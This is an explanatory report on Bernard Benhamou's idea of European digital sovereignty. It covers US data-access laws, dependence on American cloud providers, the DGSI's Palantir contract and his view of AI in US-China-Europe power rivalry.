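# Bernard Benhamou on digital sovereignty and the geopolitics of AI

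## Who is Bernard Benhamou, and what does he mean by digital sovereignty?

Bernard Benhamou is a French internet-policy specialist and former government official. He is secretary general of the Institut de la souveraineté numérique, a policy institute founded in 2015. For about twenty years he has argued that European states are losing the ability to govern themselves because they rely on technology that foreign companies control. He wants them to recover digital sovereignty, which is the ability of a state, or of the European Union, to decide for itself about the technologies, data and networks it depends on.

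The phrase "digital sovereignty" was obscure when Benhamou began to use it, but it is now routine in French politics, and governments have put it in ministers' titles. His thinking about it grew out of a much narrower dispute over who should run the internet's domain name system.

### The negotiations of 2003 to 2006

Benhamou told French deputies in a sworn hearing that he worked from 2003 to 2006 as "sherpa" to France's ambassador in the United Nations talks on internet governance (Assemblée nationale, *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Bernard Benhamou*, 2026). A sherpa is the adviser who prepares a negotiator's positions. The talks were part of the World Summit on the Information Society, which met in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. According to La Coste's *The International Governance of Internet* (2006), the summit had more participants from civil society than any previous UN summit.

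Much of the dispute concerned the domain name system, which translates between the names people use, such as those ending in .fr or .com, and the numbers computers use to find one another on the internet. The top level of the system is a single reference file, the root, which lists every ending and the machines that answer queries about it. Whoever edits the root can create or delete an ending. Deleting .fr would in principle make every address under it unreachable.

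During the 1990s one computer scientist, Jon Postel, looked after these functions at the University of Southern California, under a contract with the US Department of Defense. In 1998 Postel tried to move some of the root servers out of the American government's control and failed, according to Maigron's *La racine du DNS* (2011). That same year responsibility passed to ICANN, an American non-profit. ICANN did the work under the control of the US Department of Commerce, according to *Les acteurs de la Gouvernance de l’internet* (2008), a guide by AFNIC, the association that manages .fr.

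A Sénat summary of 2006 judged that the management of the internet's essential resources, which was ICANN's job, had clearly improved since 1998. The objection to ICANN was political, because one government, the United States, had final authority over resources that every other government was coming to rely on. The article *Icann* (2005) reported that critics openly attacked this arrangement at the Tunis summit. The summit left American oversight in place and set up a discussion forum, which first met in Athens in October 2006. Washington gave up its supervisory role only in the autumn of 2016.

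Benhamou has said repeatedly at hearings that his State Department counterparts in those years used to tell the Europeans that they could only whine, because they had no industry and could slow the Americans down only with lawsuits and rules. He resented the remark but seems to have partly accepted it. His later position, that regulation fails without European companies behind it, is close to theirs.

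After the UN talks, he became interministerial delegate for internet uses. He has also taught these subjects at Sciences Po and Panthéon-Sorbonne.

### The 2006 article and the origin of the term

At the end of the negotiations, Benhamou and Laurent Sorbier, who had advised Prime Minister Jean-Pierre Raffarin on the information society, wrote a paper on what Benhamou had learned. *Sovereignty and Digital Networks* (Benhamou and Sorbier, 2006) appeared in the journal *Politique étrangère* that September. Its immediate subject was American control of domain names, which Benhamou and Sorbier contrasted with three principles they saw the European Union trying to save: interoperability (any network can exchange data with any other), accessibility, and neutrality (carriers do not favour some traffic over the rest).

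The closing lines, which Benhamou read out to deputies in 2026, go further. They argue that as states move their essential functions onto the network, the internet takes on the shape of the state, and that the basic instruments of sovereignty will soon become "inseparable from the tools of technological power" (translated). Because such tools can serve any regime, a democratic project has to underpin them, which the closing lines call the only question that matters. Benhamou gave examples of these functions in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Bernard Benhamou* (2020), telling deputies that defence, policing, public health, city management and education all ran partly on digital systems.

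The weak step in Benhamou's argument is the one from a state's use of digital technology to its sovereignty. States have always bought foreign goods to carry out their functions, and nobody says that a ministry with imported lorries has lost its independence. The legal scholar Brunessen Bertrand made a similar point in 2021, in a text that appears in DICE's *Dossier bibliographique* (2024). She wrote that the expression "digital sovereignty" jars on lawyers and political scientists, and that tying a microprocessor or rare earths to the power of the state can look rash. She thought the term pointed to a "sovereignty in reverse" (translated), meaning the many ways in which digital technology undermines states. In her view, only action at European scale could limit these effects. Benhamou's argument must therefore also assume that a digital supplier, unlike a lorry maker, keeps a hold over its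 customer after the sale. The root was one example in 2006, and his later ones come from cloud computing and data-analysis software.

He also told the 2026 hearing that the article's last sentence contains the first known use of "souveraineté numérique". Others have accepted this claim. *Il est temps de concevoir les prochaines générations de technologies clés* (2022), a Souveraine Tech interview with him, introduces him as the father of the term.

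The rival claimant is Pierre Bellanger, head of the radio station Skyrock, who wrote a book with the phrase as its title. In May 2019 he testified under oath to senators investigating digital sovereignty. He spoke of "the concept of digital sovereignty that I developed" (translated) and traced the effort back to 1993, when he proposed that France Télécom start an internet service (Longuet, 2019, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d’enquête sur la souveraineté numérique*). The committee's chairman dated the book to January 2014, but a library record lists it as 2015 (Bellanger, 2015, *La souveraineté numérique*). Both dates are at least seven years after the article.

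The two claims do not directly contradict each other. Bellanger says he developed the concept, while Benhamou's claim concerns the use of the phrase, and Bellanger offered the senators no dated use of it from before 2006. The limited independent evidence is consistent with Benhamou's claim but does not settle it. In Annales des Mines' *La souveraineté numérique* (2023), Julien Nocetti, a researcher on the geopolitics of data, writes that the idea appeared in France in the middle to late 2000s, under the influence of the Geneva and Tunis debates. This matches the period and origin of Benhamou's phrase, but Nocetti does not say who wrote it first, so it can safely be called only the "first known" use. Any credit also belongs equally to Sorbier, whom the title "father of the term" leaves out. The phrase appears only in the last sentence of their article, which makes it a coinage more than a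 theory. Regardless of who used it first, Bellanger built a whole programme around it, including a state commissariat and a sovereign operating system, neither of which was created.

### The institute

Benhamou says he "helped create" the institute (translated), after he and others conceived it in 2014 and 2015. This probably explains why the trade magazine CIO dates it to 2014 and he dates it to 2015. It is legally a non-profit association, and he describes its members as academics and entrepreneurs. Translucide's *Institut de la Souveraineté Numérique* (2024), a directory entry, lists its aims as bringing digital companies and other large firms together around European digital sovereignty, educating citizens and their representatives, and proposing technical, legal and political measures.

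The institute works as a think tank. Working groups of experts, academics and business leaders hold hearings and draft recommendations. The institute sets up groups that its scientific council recommends or one of its members proposes. UP' Magazine's *L'ISN lance les Cahiers de la souveraineté numérique* announced the institute's first collection of papers, on European democracies and the "black box". The contributors included a member of parliament, a palaeoanthropologist from the Collège de France, the president of the French search engine Qwant and the chief executive of the French software firm Jamespot. More recently the institute has published a report on artificial intelligence in Europe, which it presented to both houses of parliament, and another, with the Hauts-de-France region, on sustainable technology.

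It is unclear who funds the institute. Neither the directory entry nor the magazine's announcement names a funder or founder. This matters somewhat because the institute recommends that governments buy from European technology companies, and people who run such companies have written for it. The missing information is not evidence that money shaped the institute's conclusions. When deputies asked Benhamou in 2026 to declare any interest that might influence his testimony, he declared none.

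### From the root to the platforms, and then to AI

By the time Washington gave up control of the root, Benhamou had turned to other issues. He said in the Souveraine Tech interview that two scandals made people other than specialists aware of the idea of digital sovereignty. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how American intelligence drew on the big internet companies. In 2018 it emerged that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had exploited Facebook users' data for political campaigning. In Benhamou's telling, companies that had seemed to be purely commercial successes turned out to have serious political effects.

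His appearance before the Senate inquiry on 23 May 2019 belongs to this platform phase. He spoke about services that companies design to be addictive and give away free to build a large, captive audience quickly. He also spoke about data brokers, little-known firms that compile and sell personal profiles, which he thought the law should eventually ban. He discussed artificial intelligence mainly as a way to extract secrets from mundane data. He told Longuet and the other senators that he had once asked the electricity distributor ERDF whether it knew its Linky smart meters could reveal a household's ethnicity or religion, and that it had no answer. But he was already saying that Europe's response had to be industrial first, and that the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, was far from enough.

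Benhamou attributed the American giants' dominance to more than one cause. When Dardayrol and Mantienne (2019) asked him in *Concurrence et numérique* about Snowden's view that these companies dominate only because no alternatives exist, he answered that this was both true and false.

In an interview on 22 April 2022, Benhamou said that when the institute began, people understood digital sovereignty as a defensive matter of quotas and tax barriers. He now wanted an offensive version, in which Europe develops its own technologies and concentrates on health, energy and the environment, transport, and finance. He expected AI to be part of most connected devices and said France's well-organised medical, land and statistical records were ideal for training it, so the question was whose companies would benefit. He also stated as fact, without giving a source, that hackers had attacked Microsoft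 Exchange mail servers to gather databases for training Chinese AI systems. In the same interview he described himself as an activist in these matters, not a witness, and it is fair to read his claims that way.

By 2026 AI had become central to Benhamou's account of digital sovereignty. That year a National Assembly inquiry examined France's "structural dependencies" and "systemic vulnerabilities" in digital technology (translated). Its rapporteur, the member who leads the questioning and writes the report, was the Green deputy Cyrielle Chatelain. According to the Assemblée nationale's record of the first hearing, the committee wanted to determine how exposed public administrations and their data are to technology from outside Europe, how far the country depends on a very small number of companies, and under what conditions French or European products could replace theirs. Benhamou testified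 on 2 April for a little under an hour and a half. He called AI the "cornerstone of the future" (translated) and said it would affect everything states and companies do, as well as how citizens take part in public debate.

Benhamou's reasoning has changed little since his 2006 article, though he now applies it to different technologies. In 2006, states depended on a file of names that they did not control. Later the concern was a handful of platforms, and now it is AI and the computing services it runs on. His remedy has changed much more, from the shared rules for a common resource that he sought as a negotiator in 2005 to the European companies he called for as a witness in 2026.

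### What the term covers

Benhamou seldom defines digital sovereignty. He remarks with some satisfaction that people used to ask him what it meant and no longer do. Bellanger defines it as "the mastery of our destiny on computer networks" (translated; quoted in Blandin, 2016, *La nouvelle donne numérique externe*). The French government's security and defence secretariat told senators that it is the capacity to remain master of "our choices, our decisions and our values" in a digitised society (translated; reproduced in Ministère des Armées, 2021). Both definitions, like Benhamou's usage, are about who decides, which distinguishes digital sovereignty from three other ideas often associated with it.

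For Benhamou, digital sovereignty does not require self-sufficiency. In 2022 he did not mind that Amazon had ordered 18 launches on Europe's Ariane 6 rocket, which he took as recognition of European quality. On microchips, he said the aim was to avoid an absolute shortage in a crisis, not only to have factories that are European from end to end. He also dismissed the idea of a European Google as absurd. *Mission de préfiguration d'un observatoire de souveraineté numérique* (Amabile, Jolie and de Mercey, 2025), a report to the French government, takes a similar approach and treats sovereignty as a matter of reducing the risks of dependence.

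Yet he can be stricter. He thinks a company should count as European only if its headquarters are in Europe, and he faulted the European Commission for giving British Telecom a €1.2 billion contract to manage sensitive communications. He did not say in either the 2022 interview or the 2026 hearing how much dependence a state can accept before it stops being sovereign. Without such a threshold, it is hard to tell which foreign purchases his principle rules out.

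Data protection also differs from sovereignty. It gives individuals rights against whoever handles their information, whether the company is French or American, while sovereignty concerns which government has final authority over that company. The two overlap in Benhamou's call to keep Europeans' data on European soil. But even in 2019 he doubted that location would be enough, given the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that lets American authorities require providers subject to US jurisdiction to hand over data stored abroad.

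Digital sovereignty is hardest to distinguish from a state's control over its own citizens' internet, because governments use the same term for that control. The Internet Society's *Explorer la souveraineté numérique et son impact sur l’Internet* (2022) opens with two cases. In Brazil, a coalition of citizens published a charter of digital sovereignty in which they asked for open technology and shared data centres. In India, the government ordered service providers to keep user information for five years. The law professor Florence G'sell said in Souveraine Tech's *La question de la souveraineté numérique renvoie directement au point de savoir* that she had long taken the term to mean the assertion of state power in cyberspace, and only later connected it with technological independence. Nocetti (2023), in *La souveraineté numérique, un instrument de politique étrangère*, observes that what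 states do in the name of digital sovereignty varies with their political regime.

Benhamou puts himself on the democratic side of this divide. For years he has described Europe as caught between American laissez-faire and Chinese surveillance, and he wants a European "third way" that respects human rights. Bellanger makes the same distinction more bluntly. He told the senators that North Korea is sovereign too, so France needs an "open sovereignty" (translated).

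Still, Benhamou has recommended that Europe ban TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, in its present form, and such a ban means a state decides which services its citizens may use. He can defend it as a measure against foreign interference, but then the difference between his idea of sovereignty and Beijing's must lie in who makes the decision and what courts and voters can do about it afterwards, rather than in the use of bans. He has said far less about this than about industry.

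## Why does he object to American companies holding European state data?

Benhamou's main objection is legal. An American company has to obey American courts and intelligence agencies wherever it keeps its servers. He therefore thinks a European state that entrusts sensitive data to such a company gives the US government a way to obtain it. He made this case to deputies on 29 October 2020, three months after the EU's Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield, an agreement under which companies sent Europeans' personal data to the United States. The court had annulled an earlier agreement, Safe Harbor, in 2015.

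According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 8* (2020), he wanted the law to reserve sensitive data for companies headquartered in Europe. He included health, political, ethnic, religious and sexual data, along with the kind of mundane data he had warned senators about in 2019. He thought such a rule was quite possible because national security lies outside the EU's powers.

Benhamou overstated one piece of evidence when he said that an order Donald Trump signed in January 2017 had deprived non-Americans of all privacy protection under American law. The order told agencies to exclude them from one statute, the Privacy Act, as far as other laws allowed. The courts have also become less favourable to his argument since 2020. A third transatlantic data agreement took effect in 2023, and the EU's General Court upheld it in September 2025, dismissing a challenge from Philippe Latombe.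 Latombe, the deputy who had questioned Benhamou in 2020 and who went on to chair the 2026 inquiry, appealed the ruling.

### How the two American laws work

Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018 to settle a dispute with Microsoft. American investigators had obtained a warrant in 2013 for emails the company stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to comply, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that the warrant did not extend abroad. The new law reversed that result while the case was before the Supreme Court.

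The law applies to federal, state and local criminal investigations. To read the content of messages or files, an investigator needs a warrant from a judge who has found probable cause to believe that they contain evidence of a crime. Investigators can get other records, such as a subscriber's name or connection logs, with a court order on a lower standard, or sometimes with only a subpoena. The provider must then produce whatever is in its "possession, custody, or control", inside or outside the United States.

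Storing data on a European server therefore does not by itself put it beyond American jurisdiction. The test is control, and a parent company that can tell its French subsidiary to copy a file usually controls that file. The same test complicates Benhamou's argument, because a European company that does enough business in the United States can also come under American jurisdiction, so a European headquarters reduces the risk but does not remove it.

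A provider can ask the court to cancel or narrow an order. The statute sets out grounds for this if the other country has a special agreement with the United States. Otherwise the provider must rely on comity, the practice by which courts weigh another state's laws against their own. Under the GDPR, a foreign court's order alone does not justify transferring data, so American law can require a company to disclose data that European law forbids it to transfer.

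FISA Section 702 is an intelligence law, and courts supervise its use much more loosely. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify the kinds of foreign intelligence they want. A special court reviews those certifications in secret, along with the procedures for choosing targets and handling data, but agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) choose individual targets without its approval. A target must be a non-American whom the agency reasonably believes to be abroad and expects to yield foreign intelligence, but need not be suspected of a crime. The government then sends the provider a directive, which the provider must carry out in secret unless it persuades the same court to set it aside. American officials reported more than 250,000 targets for 2023.

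Unlike the CLOUD Act, Section 702 has no explicit clause on foreign servers, so whether it applies to a European data centre is partly a matter of interpretation. But it requires the provider to help, which makes it hard for an American company to refuse on the grounds that the data is stored in Paris. Congress renewed the law for two years in 2024 and was debating it again in May 2026.

### Microsoft's reply

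Benhamou told the inquiry on 2 April 2026 that an American host could gain access to French health data on a massive scale if American authorities asked (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 19*, 2026). Six weeks later the inquiry questioned Microsoft, Google and Amazon, also under oath. Corine de Bilbao, president of Microsoft France, said that the CLOUD Act allows no automatic, massive or untargeted access. A judge has to approve any request for content, on probable cause that the data contain evidence of a serious and specific crime such as terrorism or child abuse. She said Microsoft challenges requests in court and has never given a French public-sector customer's data to a foreign authority (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026).

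De Bilbao's account of the CLOUD Act is closer to the statute than Benhamou's claim of "massive" access, but she made the law sound narrower than it is. The Act requires a serious crime only for requests from foreign governments that have signed agreements with Washington, not for American warrants. She also left out the records that investigators can get without a warrant.

Chatelain and Latombe then asked whether Microsoft would be legally obliged to hand over French data once it had lost every appeal. De Bilbao replied that no public administration's data had ever gone to the Americans and that there had been one case involving a private company in three years. She did not answer yes or no, saying that she was not a specialist and would reply in writing. Chatelain took this as a yes, and she was right about the law. Anton Carniaux, then Microsoft France's head of legal and public affairs,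 had been more direct in June 2025, telling a Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to the American authorities without French consent. Google's representative said that his company complies with orders from both French and American judges.

The companies were least informative about Section 702, the law that matters most to Benhamou's argument about intelligence agencies. De Bilbao said Microsoft had once defeated a FISA order in court. Google's representative explained that American rules allow the company to publish the number of requests only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 500. Amazon's representative said the company had never responded to a request, even a secret one, by giving the American government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States. Latombe doubted that anyone could publish an exact count of secret requests, so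 although the companies' record is reassuring, outsiders cannot fully check it.

Encryption is the strongest part of Microsoft's reply. If only the customer holds the key, Microsoft can hand over only unreadable files. The protection is weaker when the customer wants the cloud to analyse the data, because the service normally has to decrypt it first. Microsoft offers "confidential computing", which isolates the data inside the processor during the analysis, but the customer then has to trust the isolation.

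France has a stricter option, a security qualification called SecNumCloud. Google's representative told the inquiry that his company cannot obtain it because its capital is American. French companies therefore run American software themselves. Orange and Capgemini created Bleu, which uses Microsoft's technology, and Thales controls S3NS, which uses Google's. This largely removes the American control that the CLOUD Act depends on, although the French operators still rely on American software. By contrast, Amazon owns its "European sovereign cloud", launched in January 2026, although European staff run it and it is designed to keep working if Europe is cut off.

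De Bilbao also pointed out that the EU has given itself a similar power. Its 2023 "e-evidence" regulation lets a member state's authorities order a provider to produce electronic evidence wherever the data are stored. Benhamou therefore cannot object to all cross-border orders without also objecting to Europe's. His complaint has to be about which government can give the orders, and what Europeans can do when that government is not their own.

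### How dependent is Europe?

Benhamou uses two figures to show the scale of the problem. The first, which he attributes to the Draghi report, is that more than 80% of the technology used in Europe comes from outside it. This is a fair paraphrase of Draghi, who wrote that the EU relies on foreign countries for over 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. But the figure does not measure how much state data American companies hold. It covers Taiwan, South Korea and Britain as well as the United States and China, and because it combines chips, software and patents, it gives little indication of which of them Europe could replace.

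He also told the inquiry, without giving a source, that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 72% of the European cloud market. That matches an estimate published in 2022 by the market research firm Synergy Research Group. Synergy's figure for 2025 was 70%, which Latombe also used when addressing the three companies in May 2026, so Benhamou's number is slightly old but not misleading.

The three companies' shares of that total differ widely. Google's representative, citing the French competition authority, said his company ranked fifth in France, with less than 10% of the market, behind Amazon, Microsoft, Orange and OVH. Amazon's representative said that only about 20% of organisations' computing is in the cloud. Both companies have an interest in looking small, but Amazon's point matters here because 72% of the cloud market is far less than 72% of Europe's data. However, the 72% figure excludes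 smaller American providers, which are subject to the same laws.

### The Health Data Hub

Benhamou thinks French governments talk about sovereignty and then buy from American companies for their most sensitive work. He told deputies that when he described the government's record to a minister's advisers as mixed, one of them corrected him and called it "schizophrenic" (translated). One of his examples was the education ministry, which had recently renewed its framework contracts with Microsoft, but he gave more weight to health and intelligence.

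The Health Data Hub is a public platform that gathers French health data for research. It followed a 2018 report on artificial intelligence by the mathematician and deputy Cédric Villani, and Microsoft's Azure cloud began hosting it in 2019. Benhamou told the 2020 hearing that the project combined everything that had gone wrong with French and European industrial policy. He said the state had not considered how its choice would affect French technology companies or the health sector over the long term. He was especially worried about insurance, because companies that know a great deal about individuals can price each person's risk, while the French system shares risk among everyone.

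That same month the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, accepted that it could not rule out an American request for the data, but it refused to suspend the platform. The health minister then promised to leave Microsoft within two years. A law of May 2024 added a duty to protect particularly sensitive public data, including the platform's, from access by non-European authorities. According to *Are We Ready?* (Guardans, 2026), a teaching case on the gap between what laws require and what gets done, three ministers still had to decide in early February 2026 whether to move the platform off Microsoft's Azure in a single step. On 2 April Benhamou was still complaining that the state found it hard to choose anyone but Microsoft. Microsoft hosted the platform from 2019 until at least early February 2026, and a decision to leave would not in itself have moved any data.

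The legal risk is real but probably small, because the platform replaces names with codes and is not an obvious place for American police or intelligence officers to look for a particular person. Benhamou's economic argument seems stronger, since a supplier that hosts data for years gains experience and a customer that finds it hard to leave. He also cited a recent leak of millions of health records, without saying which one. A leak shows that such data are valuable, but data held by a French host can be stolen too.

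Sovereignty is also incomplete in hospitals' own data stores, which are separate from the Hub. Boero (2026) reports in *75 millions d'euros pour les données de santé des hôpitaux* that the public authorities put €75 million into them, and that in November 2026 the Cour des comptes, the national audit office, acknowledged progress but regretted that the work on sovereignty was unfinished.

### Palantir and the DGSI

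Benhamou considers the DGSI's use of Palantir possibly more serious. Palantir is an American company that sells software for combining and searching large collections of data. Peter Thiel co-founded it, and In-Q-Tel, the CIA's investment fund, was an early backer. The DGSI turned to Palantir's Gotham platform after the attacks of November 2015, when French services were struggling to connect information scattered across several systems. Molle, in *French spy service drops Palantir in favour of French company, says Lecornu*, reports that the DGSI signed a first contract in 2016 and renewed it in 2019 and 2022, while officials described the arrangement as a stopgap. In December 2025 the DGSI renewed the contract for three more years. In *Renouvellement du contrat de la DGSI à Palantir*, the opposition deputy Saintoul (2026) asked the interior minister to explain the latest renewal. He pointed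 out that the DGSI had launched a tender for a replacement in 2022, and that the minister, as head of the service in 2018, had said he wanted a French or European product.

In his 2026 testimony, Benhamou called it a delusion to think that confidentiality agreements could withstand a request from the NSA. He also said it was an illusion to believe that no data could leave a supposedly closed system through updates or visits by engineers.

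Palantir had answered much of this five years earlier. Fabrice Brégier, then president of Palantir France and a former head of Airbus, told deputies in March 2021 that the company does not host its customers' data and has access to them only when a customer asks its engineers for help. For the most sensitive uses, the software runs on the customer's own servers. The engineers who supported French counter-terrorism were French and had security clearance from the interior ministry. Brégier said the CLOUD Act did not apply to Palantir because it was not a cloud provider, and that he knew of no American request. When Latombe pointed out that he had not answered on FISA, Brégier said he did not know what Latombe was referring to, and that Palantir could not transfer the data even under pressure (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 48*, 2021).

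Benhamou is right that a contract cannot override a statute. But the NSA can compel a company to hand over only data the company can reach, so Brégier is probably right about the CLOUD Act if the DGSI keeps its data on its own isolated servers. Brégier's answer on FISA is weaker, and the law has changed since he gave it. In 2024 Congress extended Section 702 to other service providers with access to equipment that stores or carries communications. Whether that could cover an engineer on a DGSI site is untested, and an engineer who complied would risk prosecution in France.

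Benhamou's claim about updates describes a possibility, and he offered no evidence that it had ever happened. An update brings new code into a closed system. Hostile code could collect data, but the data would still need a way out, such as a network link or a device that someone carries out of the building. The DGSI can control both, but it cannot easily inspect every line of a large program it did not write, so it still has to trust the supplier to some extent.

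Brégier also said that customers could leave at any time, because they own what they build on the platform and can reuse it elsewhere. The journalist Olivier Tesquet, who appeared alongside him, recalled that when the New York police left Palantir, they struggled to recover the analyses made with its software, although they owned the underlying data. In the DGSI's case, the obstacle was the lack of a replacement. Brégier said that French companies had offered in 2016 to build one in three years for about €500 million, and that they still had no working product.

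Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced on 16 June 2026 that a French company, ChapsVision, would replace Palantir at the DGSI. He said France could not depend on partners that could cut off its supply, days after Washington restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's most advanced AI models. Benhamou had criticised the Palantir contract since at least 2020, but there is no evidence that he influenced the decision.

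ChapsVision reported revenue of €200 million in 2025, far less than Palantir's $4.5 billion, according to a France 24 and AFP report that Modern Ghana republished. Its platform, ArgonOS, collects and cleans material such as phone recordings, satellite images and emails, then links people and events in a graph. An investigator can use the graph to find a shared connection between two suspects who never contacted each other. ChapsVision holds both parts of the state contract, which covers several ministries and agencies.

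The announcement did not end Palantir's contract. The company said the same day that the contract remained "fully in force", and Lecornu's office told AFP that keeping it would avoid a gap in capacity. The contract, renewed in December, runs until 2028. The government gave no timetable for the change, and Baba Aissa (2026), in *Validée sur le papier, pas encore sur le terrain*, expected it to take years. At the end of August, ChapsVision, the chosen successor, was due to begin equipping the DGSI "in the coming months" (translated), according to Journal du Net's *ChapsVision* (2026).

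### The Dutch veto on Solvinity

In June 2026 attention turned to the Dutch government's veto of the sale of Solvinity to the American group Kyndryl. Solvinity is a Dutch company that manages computing for public bodies, including systems behind DigiD, the login that Dutch residents use for public services. The sale appears to be the $115 million deal that the Netherlands blocked on national security grounds, according to the Greek news article *Η Ευρώπη «ρίχνει πόρτα» στη Silicon Valley* (Νιάκα, 2026). It would have put Solvinity under an American parent, and so brought its data within reach of the CLOUD Act's test of control, even if no servers moved.

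The French magazine Atlantico (2026) ran two pieces featuring Benhamou that started from the veto. The editors' introduction to the second, *IA : après les restrictions de modèles* (2026), links the Dutch decision to the CLOUD Act, FISA, the 80% figure and the threat of a "kill switch" that would let Washington cut off American services. The wording is the editors', but it closely follows Benhamou's testimony in April.

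A veto is much easier than France's task at the DGSI. The Dutch government only had to keep its existing supplier, whereas the DGSI has to move ten years of work to a new platform while Palantir's contract continues.

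## How does he think AI shifts power between the United States, China and Europe?

Benhamou expects AI to be used throughout industry, war and public debate, so he thinks the countries that own the leading systems will gain power over those that rent them. At the 2026 hearing he said the only thing he agreed with Vladimir Putin on was that the leaders in AI will dominate the world. He said that if Europe is marginalized, it will lose much of its freedom in foreign policy and its economic strength.

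When Benhamou discusses industry, he considers robots as much as chatbots, and he expects AI and robotics together to produce new factories like China's "dark factories", which run without workers. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn mainly from text and are poor at predicting how physical objects behave. Benhamou pointed to Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who has returned to Paris to build "world models" meant to overcome this weakness. Benhamou also told the Assemblée nationale that AI is already a weapon, and cited the use of Palantir to coordinate military operations in Ukraine.

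Ukraine is a mixed example. Rented American software has helped it resist a larger invader, but the risk lies in what a supplier can do later. Satellite internet illustrates this risk better than Palantir does. Because SpaceX controlled its Starlink service, it could and did limit Ukraine's use of it without any order from Washington (Chavez, 2026, *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*).

A supplier's power over a customer depends on how easily the customer can switch. A firm that loses one chatbot can subscribe to another, and nobody can remotely switch off a model the firm has downloaded onto its own machines. The firm is much worse off if it has built its work around one supplier, or if every good alternative is subject to the same government. Benhamou doubts that Europe has an inexpensive way to avoid this dependence. He dismissed the claim that the Chinese company DeepSeek built its model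 for $6 million, because the computing platform behind it was worth billions. He also worried that American investors in Mistral, France's leading AI company, might one day move it abroad. Mistral is less American than he implied, since the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML became its largest shareholder in September 2025.

### The "three empires"

Benhamou told deputies that Europe is, for the first time in its history, the target of three empires at once: China, Russia and the United States. He said all three want to weaken it politically and democratically. He was answering Chatelain, who had asked why European technology giants would behave any better than American ones. Benhamou replied that they might well behave as badly, but they would not have a hostile government behind them. Chatelain agreed that the three powers want to weaken Europe, and added that some Europeans do too.

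Russia's hostility is the easiest to show because Russia is fighting a war on the EU's border, and several European governments have accused its intelligence services of sabotage and disinformation.

The evidence about the United States is more recent but substantial. Ifri (2026), a French foreign-policy institute, reports that the US administration uses diplomatic, economic and information pressure to weaken European digital rules. American officials, who used to complain of protectionism, now also accuse the EU of censorship and call it democratically illegitimate. The White House's national security strategy of December 2025 proposed cultivating resistance within European nations to the continent's current direction. But it also said that America needs a strong Europe, and Ifri notes that not all Republicans support the pressure campaign.

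The claim fits China least well. Beijing sells Europe far more than it buys and wants to keep that market. Its diplomats regularly praise European "strategic autonomy" because a Europe that made its own decisions would be less useful to Washington. But China's restrictions on rare-earth exports did hurt European manufacturers in 2025, and its trade has helped Russia withstand sanctions.

Russia, the United States and China all put pressure on Europe, but the evidence points to separate conflicts more than to a shared aim. Russia wants Europe to stop helping Ukraine, the United States wants lighter rules for its companies, and China wants customers. The United States and China also treat each other as their main rival in AI. Benhamou is right that the American stance has changed, since the United States encouraged European integration for decades after 1945. But if the three powers have separate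 aims, Europe can still bargain with one to resist another, rather than having to defend itself against all of them.

### Silicon Valley and Trump

Benhamou regards the big American technology companies and the Trump administration as allies, and he presents Peter Thiel as the alliance's theorist. Thiel argues in *Zero to One* (2014) that founders should seek a monopoly, because competition drives profits towards zero while a monopoly can afford to plan ahead and invest. By a monopoly he means a company whose product is so good that nothing else comes close, and he defends its profits as a reward for invention. Benhamou reads the theory as a plan for dominance, in which a few companies reshape whole sectors such as health.

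He also told deputies, correctly, that Thiel helped finance Vice President J. D. Vance. Thiel had employed Vance at an investment firm and gave about $15 million to a group supporting Vance's 2022 Senate campaign. The money helps explain Vance's rise, but it does not show that Thiel decides the administration's policy on Europe.

Benhamou's third example is Elon Musk, who he said wants the European Union to end. In December 2025, after the European Commission fined his social network X, Musk publicly wrote that the EU should be abolished and its powers returned to individual countries.

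Musk is less typical of the industry than this account suggests. EUISS (2025), the EU's security research institute, reports that technology companies contributed nearly $268 million to Trump's 2024 campaign. Musk alone gave more than $240 million of that, or about nine-tenths. The heads of Amazon, Meta, Apple, OpenAI and Alphabet were more cautious, and each gave $1 million to the inauguration after Trump had won.

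In *Les nouveaux conseillers du prince*, El Hilali (2025) argues that most of these executives were opportunists and that only Musk was a sincere convert. Mark Zuckerberg's decision to end fact-checking at Meta, for example, reduced the risk of a fight with Trump and a Republican Congress. El Hilali also expected Trump and Musk to fall out, because Trump wanted to use the federal government and Musk wanted to shrink it. They quarrelled publicly three months later.

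El Hilali traces the partnership between Washington and the industry back well before Trump. In 1996 Congress protected internet companies from most liability for what their users post. After the attacks of 2001, the intelligence agencies came to rely on the companies' data, while the companies began to expect the government to help them resist foreign regulation. This history supports Benhamou's view that American companies have a powerful state behind them. It also suggests that Europe would face much of the same pressure under another president.

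Anthropic, a leading American AI company, complicates the idea of an alliance. Benhamou praised its chief executive, Dario Amodei, for refusing to let others use its AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, but he mistakenly said the dispute was with Amodei's former employer. It was with the Pentagon, which responded by declaring Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). An American company can evidently defy its government over a contract, but it has much less choice when the government issues a legal order.

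### The kill switch

Benhamou told the inquiry in April 2026 that European governments fear the "kill switch", a sudden cut-off of the American services they depend on, and that this fear is one reason they do not enforce their own laws against American companies. He insisted that the risk was not hypothetical.

Chavez explains that Washington's ability to do this rests mainly on two sets of powers. Under sanctions law, the Treasury can name a person or organisation, and American firms must then stop doing business with them. Under export-control law, the Commerce Department can bar the supply of a technology based on its destination, its use or the type of user, including the user's nationality. As with orders for data, a contract does not protect the customer from these powers.

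Benhamou gave the example of a magistrate of the International Criminal Court, whom he did not name. The French word *magistrat* covers both judges and prosecutors, so he could have meant either the French judge Nicolas Guillou or the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan. Guillou, whom the United States sanctioned in August 2025, told *Le Monde* that American companies including Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts. Khan reportedly lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States sanctioned him over the court's arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu.

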